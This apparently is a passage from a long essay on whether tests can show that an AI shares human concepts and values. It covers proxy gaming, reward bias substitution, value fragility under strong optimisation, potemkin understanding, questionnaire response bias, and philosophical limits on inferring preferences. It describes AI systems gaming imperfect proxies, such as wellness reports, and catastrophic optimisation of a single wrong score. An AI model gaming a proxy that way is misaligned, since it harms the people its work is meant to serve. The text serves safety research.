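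More data of the same kind may not fix this, just as more questions with true reports don't help in the care home. In simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that standard methods soon stopped improving with more comparisons, and that the extra comparisons only strengthened their reliance on the wrong features. Adding a stated reason to each preference helped. Accuracy on comparisons from outside the training conditions also predicted how the robot would behave, with a correlation of 0.92.

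*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses ties, which are pairs of equally good answers, and picks those that will most reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features. In the care home, a useful tie would be two plans that keep the same number of residents well but result in different numbers of reports.

These remedies work best when someone already suspects which feature is wrong. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic method for finding such features. It searched a benchmark of human preferences for surface features that predict which answer people prefer, and it found known length and formatting biases without any hints. In one part of the benchmark, it tried 95 candidates and found nothing. There may have been nothing to find, or the method may have been unable to express what was there, and the result alone doesn't show which.

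Fixing one feature can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and a penalty for long answers. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (pieces of words) to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But the model became more confident, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 percent to 41 percent. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in trivia accuracy.

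Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it to another feature. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because a model trained on the corrected reward will produce different answers. The tester can tell the two apart by examining those new answers and tracking the other features that might have changed. The team surveyed 30 published studies of such corrections, and none reported enough information to do this.

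### When a small mismatch matters

A mismatch does little harm if it is small for every plan the AI could choose. Suppose the number of residents who report being well is always within one of the number who are well. The AI's favourite plan then has at most two fewer well residents than the best plan, because the reports can make the chosen plan look one better than it is and the best plan look one worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general version, in which an error of at most ε on every policy makes the chosen policy at most 2ε worse than the best one. But it adds that an error which is small on the tested examples may be much larger on the policies that optimisation reaches.

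In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) assume a very strong test, which guarantees that the AI's score equals the human score in all but a small fraction of the possible states of the world. They show that if people consider no state perfect, an AI with a single wrong score can pass this test and then, with enough optimising power, bring about the state that people like least.

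One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People would most like both trains to go straight, and the trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | Human score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An AI that picks a setting at random gets an average human score of 0.5. If it instead favours high scores, choosing each setting with a probability proportional to e^(k × score), where k is its optimising power, the average human score falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50. With 20 switches there are about a million settings. If only one score is wrong, a tester who checks 10,000 settings at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding it, but a strong optimiser will find it if it is the highest score.

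Cross and colleagues also proved that in a continuous world, no limit on the size or frequency of disagreements rules out such an AI unless the limit requires perfect agreement. They prove this by adding a very thin spike to the human scores at the worst state. They acknowledge that this is an unnatural way for an AI's values to go wrong, and that they have shown only that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

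This matters a good deal for missing features. An AI with no concept of a crash might just subtract a fixed amount for each train that turns. In the human scores, a turn by train 2 takes off 0.2 and a turn by train 1 takes off 0.5, so the AI gives the crash a score of 0.2. That is too high, but it is still the lowest of the four scores, and the AI will send both trains straight on however strongly it optimises.

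A missing feature is more worrying when the AI can trade it for something it counts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, or 14.1 in total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, in a model like this, an optimiser that settles on a final state always drives the features missing from its objective to their lowest possible values.

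Optimising for only some of the features people care about can still be better than doing nothing. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, an optimiser pursues happiness and ignores beauty. If the world starts with 2 units of each, it ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, a slight gain in total. If it starts with 3 of each, it ends in the same state, but the total has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. Neth's condition for a loss is that today's world has some of a feature the optimiser ignores, and that every possible world with the least amount of that feature is worse than today's. This seems likely to hold for much of what people care about.

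Even an AI that uses the same features as its tester can have the wrong values. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant AI that, like its owners, cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weighs them differently than its owners do, it may serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. But a preference test can catch this kind of error when rewards are weighted sums of shared features.

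Since strong optimisation causes much of the harm, some proposals limit it. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the top fraction of their options instead of always taking the best one. At the junction with 20 switches, a system that chose from its top-ranked 1 percent of settings would pick a single disastrous setting among them about once in 10,000 tries. It would also lose some of the benefit of choosing well.

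Neth suggests optimising only until things start to get worse, and then looking for a better objective. People would only have to notice whether life is improving, which is much easier than measuring everything they value. In the care home, a manager who relied on the residents' reports would see the reports improve and let the AI carry on.

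## Does passing a test written for people show that an AI has the human concept?

Before the care-home tester asks about her AI's values, she could check whether it has her concept of being well. She might test it as she would a new member of staff, by asking what "well" means and going through a few cases. Researchers similarly use school exams to find out what language models understand, and questionnaires to find out about their personality and values. But people designed these tests for other people, and some of the reasons they work on people may not hold for a model.

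### Why short exams work

A teacher can't check every use a pupil might make of a concept, so to test whether the pupil understands haiku (poems of three lines with five, seven and five syllables), the teacher asks for a definition or shows the pupil a few poems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, and do so consistently. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

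They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that takes any relevant piece of text, such as a poem, and returns 1 if the text is a valid case and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that people can have, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

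So a person who gets every keystone question right must have the correct interpretation.

Suppose, for simplicity, that people could misunderstand haiku in only two ways, shown in the second and third rows. The fourth row shows a mistake that only a model makes.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 6-6-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | haiku | not a haiku | not a haiku |
| The middle line has eight syllables | not a haiku | haiku | not a haiku |
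| Any three lines will do | haiku | haiku | haiku |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | haiku | not a haiku | haiku |

If only people who understand haiku reject a 5-8-5 poem, that poem is a keystone set by itself, meaning that a person who judges it correctly must understand the concept. A model that checks only for a total of 17 syllables also rejects the poem, because it has 18, and so passes the test. It will later accept a 6-6-5 poem, which has 17 syllables but lacks the 5-7-5 pattern. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages that were supposedly all facade.

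Their main result is that keystones are a valid test for models if models can have exactly the interpretations that people can have. This condition is stricter than necessary. Keystones would still work if models made only some of the mistakes people make, because the questions already rule out all human mistakes. The test breaks if models can make mistakes that people don't.

The proof that two questions are enough for the island test relies on Brown and colleagues' assumption that the robot scores the world on the tester's features, which leaves few ways for it to differ from the tester. Examiners can similarly keep an exam short because they know from experience how pupils go wrong. Nobody has that experience with a new kind of model, so a longer exam helps only if it happens to include something like the 6-6-5 poem.

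### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone and then checked whether the model could use the concept. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model had to say whether examples were real instances of a concept, write an instance, and edit an example so that it did or didn't qualify. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to rhyme when asked to use it, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

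The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed at these rates:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row needs the extra column because guessing gets half of the classification questions right. The team doubled the error rate on those questions so that a value of 1 would match guessing.

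*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this doubling inflates the numbers. It then halves all three rates, although the paper doubled only the one for classification. Its better objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students memorise definitions to pass exams and then can't apply them, so people may have the same gap between defining a concept and using it. The post guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. That seems right, but the study's support for it rests on its authors' judgment that no person who understood the concept would fail in some of the ways the models did.

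One could also object that a single definition is too small a test. The team simulated longer exams, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found that models that passed were only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right. But even a model that gets 95 percent of such questions right would get ten in a row only about 60 percent of the time.

A model that fails may have a stable concept with different boundaries, like the 17-syllable rule, which a tester could hope to map, or it may have no stable concept at all. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, asked whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So a good deal of its trouble was inconsistency, which the reasoning model o3-mini mostly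 avoided, contradicting itself less than 2 percent of the time.

A second test is harder to interpret. When a model answered an exam question correctly, the team had it write related questions, answer them, and grade the answers. One Claude model correctly worked out that two people at a family reunion were third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer. On this test, o3-mini's grades were wrong about 33 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-4o, so the more consistent model did worse. The LessWrong post notes that this is odd but doesn't explain it. Because the same model writes the questions, answers them, and grades the answers, a bad grade could come from a mistake at any stage.

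The seven models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have rerun the benchmark on 2026 models, which would probably do much better at rhymes and syllables. That would make the failure rates out of date, but the point about keystones would still hold, because it depends on which mistakes a model can make, not how many. A definition is an especially poor keystone for a language model, because the model was trained on textbooks that contain definitions.

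### Knowing what someone believes

More recent evidence concerns the concept of belief, which matters a great deal for judging people's needs. An AI in the care home should know when a resident believes the stairs are dry but they are wet. It should also be able to predict that he will walk down them as usual. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested these two abilities separately in three fairly small open models.

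The SimpleToM benchmark uses two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something, such as a hidden defect in food at a shop. The model has to say whether the character knows about it, predict what the character will do, and judge whether that behaviour is reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B answered the first question correctly 99.4 percent of the time, but the second only 28.9 percent of the time. Each question has two possible answers, so the second score is much worse than guessing. The model seems to have often predicted what someone who knew the hidden fact would do, even though it could say that the character didn't know it.

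A reminder about the character's mental state raised correct predictions to 63.2 percent. So the model could often use the character's belief when reminded of it, and much of its failure came from not using it unprompted. Solved examples helped about as much, raising correct predictions to 66 percent. But they also lowered the model's accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26 percent to 14 percent, so improving one use of a concept can damage another.

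The gap between recognising and applying does not always appear. On a second benchmark, OpenToM, it ranged from 8.5 percentage points down to slightly below zero. On a third, DynToM, which follows mental states as they change, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions than on the recognition questions. Both benchmarks compare rather different kinds of question, with different numbers of options, so small gaps on them may well come from those differences.

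Saxena and colleagues also cite clinical research on people who can identify what others believe but have trouble using those beliefs to predict behaviour, which suggests that humans can show this pattern too. An examiner who assumes that someone who recognises a belief can also use it will still usually be right about people, but she would usually have been wrong about Llama on SimpleToM. The largest model in the study had 20 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether she would also be wrong about the largest current models.

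### What a questionnaire score means

Unlike exams, value and personality questionnaires have no right answers, so the tester has to rely on a score meaning the same thing for a model as for a person. Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, describe it as a test measuring the same construct in the same way across groups. Two respondents with the same amount of a trait should be equally likely to give any particular answer, whichever group they belong to. Ye and colleagues think models raise a more basic question of whether a word like "values" refers to the same thing in a model as in a person.

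A pair of items from a standard personality test shows how the requirement can fail. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, model each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise.

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The sign k is +1 for items like the first and −1 for items like the second. The term b is response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

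If F and R are the respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item, the trait is estimated by m + (F − R)/2 and the bias by (F + R)/2 − m. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), four respondents might look like this:

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Estimated neuroticism | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Calm person | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
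| Person in between | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Model that agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The model gets the same neuroticism score as the person in between, but its answers contain no information about worrying. A tester would conclude that the model was extremely anxious from the first item alone, or extremely calm from the second alone. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites a study in which real models answered this way, agreeing both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

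Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with one kind of item agreed less with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between +0.61 and +0.81. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but excluding them did not change the sign of the correlation for any trait.

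If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents. For neuroticism, that is 9 percent for people and 84 percent for models. Across all five traits, it is 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, quote the same ranges as shares of the variance in responses, which is slightly off because the original figures are shares of the stable differences between respondents. They don't mean that bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of any particular model's answers.

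The models' trait estimates cluster near the middle of the scale on every trait, which is where bias alone would put them. In principle, bias could also account for a high share of the differences between models if developers had trained every model to be equally agreeable. There would then be hardly any real differences in agreeableness, so even a little bias would account for most of the differences that remained. But in that case the estimates should cluster near the agreeable end of the scale.

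Some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so the bias also doesn't look like simple eagerness to please. It is weaker in more capable models. Across the tests that had both kinds of item, it averaged 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for ten commercial models (including versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4), and 0.09 for the average person.

Ordinary checks of a questionnaire's quality can make this worse. Psychologists often use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently related items are answered, and values close to 1 are considered good. The models' alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on tests where all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, but around zero or below on balanced tests. Across 29 tests, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −0.41 for people. So a tester who chose a questionnaire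 for its high alpha would tend to choose one that measured the bias.

Tests that ask for choices have the same weakness. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that tends to pick B regardless of its content will appear to prefer risk. Meyer and colleagues found that models' apparent consistency on such tasks also collapsed once the risky option appeared in both positions.

GYROval itself may be affected by the order of its options. In each of 224 everyday scenarios, it asks 20 models to choose between two legitimate courses of action, one more traditional or obedient and the other more secular or independent. An automatic check was able to identify which option counted towards the score in 141 items, and it was the second option in 129 of them. Didenko and colleagues never swapped the options in the main run. They take the fairly stable ranking of the models across topics, roles,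 languages and sampling settings as evidence that the benchmark measures something real, but a model that consistently favoured second options would also keep its place in the ranking. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, though no details of its size survive, and the team plans a rerun with the options swapped.

### Scores and behaviour

A questionnaire could have all these faults and still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked this for sexism, racism and morality in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models an established questionnaire on each trait, and then a task that should reveal the same trait. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race. For morality, they gave advice about everyday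 dilemmas.

Rewording the items mostly made no more difference to the models than to people, but reversing the order of the answer options did. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire when the options were reversed, a change that has little effect on people.

Models that scored higher on the racism questionnaire tended to score higher on the sexism one, with a correlation of 0.47, as psychologists would expect in people. But high scores did not reliably go with the matching behaviour. The positive correlations between scores and behaviour were weak, and those for sexism and racism were negative, in some cases strongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, but its letters for women were full of words about warmth and community, which can count against women in hiring. A tester who relied on the questionnaires would have preferred some of the more biased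 models.

The tasks may partly explain this. Counting stereotyped words in letters captures only one way sexism might show, and a correlation over 16 models (one couldn't follow the task instructions) is imprecise. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't. If so, the test score partly measures whether the model detects that the topic is sensitive.

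The questionnaires may also ask about the wrong things. They measure traits on which people differ, such as sexism and extroversion, but models may differ on other traits. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about habits that researchers have documented in language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers in one half of the data fell into five groups, which reappeared in the other half, and alpha was at least 0.93 for each group.

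Contreras then collected 2,500 answers that the models had given to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these for the same five tendencies, and three language models rated all 2,500.

| Tendency | Correlation of self-description with human ratings | Correlation of AI judges with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
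| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.09 with people's ratings of them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than most models, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. The human ratings were noisy, but a perfect questionnaire could still have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Verbosity is a doubtful exception, because the margin of error for its correlation includes zero and the self-descriptions hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

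The last column bears on whether the models have the human concept. On guardedness, the AI judges mostly agreed with people about which models were cautious, so they seem to apply something close to the human concept when judging another model's answers. Yet models' accounts of their own caution were no use. The most natural explanation is that they have roughly the right concept but little knowledge of their own behavior. A tester who took the failed self-descriptions as proof of an alien concept would make the same sort of mistake as the adult who thinks a child is greedy because of the shape of a glass.

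AI judges are not a safe substitute for people, though. On responsiveness, a broad measure of being a good assistant, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. With 25 models, this difference is suggestive at best. But a developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought it worked.

### How strict should the standard be?

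Defenders of questionnaires can fairly say that human surveys don't meet the strict standard either. Didenko and colleagues describe a long dispute over this among researchers who compare cultures. Christian Welzel built an index of "emancipative values" from the World Values Survey, one of the surveys that *Do LLMs Have Values?* puts to models. Sokolov found that the index fails invariance across countries, and that only its part about reproductive choice means the same thing everywhere. Welzel and others reply that strict invariance is too much to ask. Meuleman and colleagues answer that ignoring it distorts the conclusions.

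If comparing values required strict invariance, nobody could use this index to compare Swedes and Egyptians, so it seems unreasonable to demand strict invariance only of models. But while two countries may understand an item about authority somewhat differently, the models in Meyer and colleagues' data failed to treat opposite statements as opposites, which is a much more basic problem. The argument is stronger for the commercial models with the least bias, some of which are nearly as stable as people.

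A second reply is that researchers can check a model's scores against its behaviour instead of comparing the model with people. Didenko and colleagues mention two groups who validated models' answers against outside criteria. Contreras cites a study in which instructing a model to adopt a personality changed both its questionnaire scores and its later writing in the expected direction. This shows that the scores reflect something real. But an instruction to be extroverted can affect scores and behaviour separately, so the study doesn't show that the scores of a model without such instructions predict its behaviour. A score that has predicted behaviour in one setting may also fail to do so in another, for the same reasons that the care-home test failed.

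The remaining option is to derive the dimensions from the models' answers. Contreras's study did this in part, since its five groups came from those answers. But every item described a habit that researchers had already noticed and named, so the grouping couldn't reveal a habit that nobody had noticed. Meyer and colleagues point to a more open method, in which models judge more than 100,000 words. A statistical analysis then separates each model's reactions to particular words from its general lean and from what all the models have in common. The results depend much less on which questions the tester chooses. But the words are still human ones, so a distinction that people have no word for could appear only as an unexplained pattern across many words.

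## Can behaviour alone show which concepts and values lie behind it?

Many of the tests described so far had faults that a better test could correct, such as too few questions or scenarios in which two features always occurred together. But could a tester with unlimited time, who saw everything an AI did, identify its concepts and values? Philosophers long ago asked a similar question about an observer trying to work out what a foreigner means, and researchers have more recently proved some results about such questions. Most of the answers are discouraging, but some matter less to a tester, because some of the differences that behaviour can't reveal could never lead to a bad choice.

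### Rabbits and emeralds

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist tries out the word whenever a rabbit appears, the speaker agrees each time, and the linguist translates it as "rabbit". But the speaker would also have agreed if "gavagai" applied to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one and at a stage of one.

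The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would have to translate the local word for "same", and he can adjust that translation too. If he takes it to mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", then "gavagai" can stand for rabbit parts and every answer still fits. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) describes Quine as claiming that one could divide up the reference of "rabbit" in any of these ways with little effect on which sentences are true.

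Quine thought there was no fact about which translation was right, which is a stronger claim than that the linguist could never find the right one. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his later view that people's dispositions to speak settle whether two expressions mean the same, if anything does. A working linguist will still choose "rabbit", following the sensible maxim that a short word probably stands for a whole thing that moves as one, but Quine held that this choice has no objective basis.

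A tester can reduce this problem by asking about trade-offs. Suppose an AI manages a nature reserve, and she wants to know whether it values rabbits or stages of rabbits. She asks if it would prefer ten rabbits that live for a day or one that lives for a year. An AI that counts rabbits would choose the ten, and an AI that adds up rabbit-days would choose the one. A follower of Quine could still describe the second AI as valuing whole rabbits in proportion to how long they live. But this description predicts the same choices as the one about stages, so the tester doesn't need to know which is correct.

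Quine also noticed that some sentences are much easier to match than others. Speakers who look at the same thing mostly agree about "Red" and "Rabbit". But whether a speaker assents to "Bachelor" on seeing a man's face depends on what the speaker knows about him. The linguist would find nothing in common among the faces, and might have to learn the language as a child does. Words for what people value are often more like "Bachelor", since people can't reliably tell from a face whether someone is lonely, for example.

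A tester should worry more about concepts that agree in every case so far but differ in later ones. Goodman (1983) gives the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t is green, so every one is also grue. We would expect the next emerald after t to be green if we went by the first pattern, but blue if we went by the second.

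Whether "green" or "grue" has a date in its definition depends on which words you start with, so the date isn't an objection to "grue" in particular. Suppose "bleen" is the same as "grue" with the two colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so to that person "green" is the word with the date. Goodman says of regularities that "you can find them anywhere", and concludes that it is pointless to base predictions on past regularities without saying which ones.

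If an AI sorts outcomes by a grue-like concept, all its answers before t will match the tester's. The dividing line could also be something other than a date, such as the end of testing or the edge of the wood in which only chanterelles have orange caps.

Goodman argued that "green" supports predictions and "grue" doesn't because of how people have used words to describe and predict the world. This is mildly reassuring about language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text in which people make predictions with "green" and hardly ever with "grue". But it doesn't help when a model has an internal feature that people have no word for, because they haven't used it to make predictions.

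### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, thought that talk of radically different concepts made no sense. He pointed out that people who describe such differences do so in their own language. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Davidson also argued that we can hardly attribute complex beliefs and intentions to a speaker unless we can translate her words. If we can't translate any of a stranger's noises, we have little reason to think those noises are a language.

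An interpreter starts out knowing neither what a speaker believes nor what her words mean, and has to assume something about one to learn about the other. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards. Suppose a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl (both are boats with two masts). You would probably conclude that he uses "yawl" differently from you, and you can conclude that only because you agree with him about masts, boats and nearly everything else. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson held that no one could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own.

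If Davidson is right, a tester who can understand an AI's answers shares a great deal with it, and any remaining disagreement is local. That shared understanding is useful, but local disagreements can still do harm. A forager who confuses chanterelles with jack-o'-lanterns disagrees with a botanist about very little, yet may poison his guests. Davidson doesn't deny that such differences exist, but he thinks there is no sharp line between having a different concept and having a different belief. This makes it harder for a tester to know which of the two to correct.

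*Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* suggests the objection that Davidson confuses whether we have reason to believe that a community speaks a language with whether it does. The objection seems especially strong for machines. Davidson treats having a set of concepts as having a language, but an AI's choices may depend on an internal feature that none of its sentences mention, so we could translate everything it wrote without discovering that feature.

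The American philosopher David Lewis gave a different reply to such puzzles in the 1980s. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things which share them really resemble each other. Green is more natural than grue. On his view, a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it and partly on how natural each candidate meaning is, so "green" means green even though past use fits grue equally well. A tester who accepted this could dismiss the strangest readings of an AI's answers.

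But Lewis's claim is about how to interpret a speaker, and the tester wants to know what the AI will do in the next wood. To predict that, she also needs the claim that training tends to produce concepts of natural properties. That may be true, but it's a claim about learning and needs its own evidence. Naturalness also doesn't rule out the rival concepts that cause trouble in practice. Having an orange cap is arguably about as natural a property as being a chanterelle, and saying that one is well is no less natural than being well.

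*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) observes that people have long asked this question about animals and infants too. The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives a fairly hopeful answer for chatbots, based on social externalism, the theory that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on what the word means in the wider community. For example, a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. His belief is still about arthritis, rather than a true belief about some other condition, because he means by the word whatever doctors mean and would accept their correction.

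Butlin argues that a chatbot can share concepts in the same way. If a medical chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on a patient's skin a tattoo, and changes its usage when the patient corrects it, it has the human concept of a tattoo. It could also have the concept of a headache without having had one. He denied that GPT-3, an early language model, shared human concepts, because its only function was to continue text, whereas a medical chatbot has the function of finding out what is wrong with someone. Developers now train chatbots to do people's work, so by his standard many of these chatbots probably have human concepts.

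The tester can check this by correcting the AI and seeing whether its usage follows. But Butlin distinguishes a concept from a conception, the collection of beliefs and examples that goes with it, and he says two thinkers can share a concept while having very different conceptions. The man with the sore thigh shares the doctor's concept and would still choose the wrong treatment. A tester is mostly worried about how an AI groups things when it chooses, which is closer to a conception. So even if Butlin is right about everything, she could still not know whether the AI will choose well.

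### Any goal fits any behaviour

Even if a tester and an AI had the same concepts, the tester might not be able to work out the AI's values by watching it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a machine that tries to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. Their mathematics doesn't depend on the observed agent being human, so it applies equally to a person watching a machine.

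They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, so that

p(R) = π.

The planner p contains all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The observer is assumed to know the whole policy π, which is far more than any tester knows, and has to work out p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, they choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

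Suppose a robot waters the plants in a greenhouse every morning. All of these accounts fit:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Healthy plants | Competently |
| Nothing, because every outcome scores zero | It waters the plants whatever it wants |
| A point for each action that it in fact takes | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To lose a point for each action that it in fact takes | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
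| Dead plants | It does what a competent planner would do with the opposite goal |

Choosing the simplest account would not reliably identify the robot's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits the robot's behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. The accounts in the middle three rows are almost as simple as the policy, because a short program can build each of them from it. The account with dead plants is about as simple as the one with healthy plants, since it adds only two minus signs.

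They also argue that a sensible account of a real agent will be more complex than the silly ones. An account of a person would have to include the exact size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They support this conjecture with examples but don't prove it. The results also depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character long. Similarly, in Goodman's puzzle, "green" is simpler than "grue" only for someone who starts with our words.

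Even seeing an agent act in every kind of environment may not reveal its reward function if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. If the observer knows that the agent is perfectly rational, the same observations are enough to learn the function, apart from differences that don't affect its choices, such as doubling every reward.

The robot waters the plants whichever explanation is true, so the difference doesn't matter as long as its policy stays the same and the tester has seen all of it. But if a developer improves the robot's planning, a robot that wants healthy plants will look after them better, while one that wanted dead plants and planned backwards will start to kill them. The tester also has to predict what the robot will do in situations she hasn't seen, and she would normally base those predictions on what she thinks it wants.

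The same result applies to people, yet they infer each other's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions, and that these can't have come from observation. For example, people assume that someone who fails at something achievable doesn't necessarily want to fail. Brown and colleagues' exact preference test also relies on a normative assumption, because it assumes that the robot is rational.

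The assumptions people use to interpret each other may fit an AI badly. This is a more realistic difficulty than a greenhouse robot that wants dead plants and plans backwards. If a good mathematician gets an easy sum wrong, her colleagues may suspect that she wasn't trying. An AI can be excellent at hard problems and poor at ones that look easier, so the same mistake is weaker evidence of what it was trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will suffice, but somebody still has to find out which assumptions are true of an AI.

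### Nearly identical answers from different representations

A language model can provide more evidence than its choices alone, because it computes a probability for every possible next token. For a large class of models, these probabilities give some information about the model's representations.

A model in this class turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), its embedding. Each possible output y has a list of its own, g(y), the unembedding. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a score for y called a logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

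p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all outputs y′).

GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers work this way in their last step. The theorems also require diversity, meaning that the embeddings must span the whole space, and so must the differences between the unembeddings. GPT-2 can easily meet this condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and its embeddings have only hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

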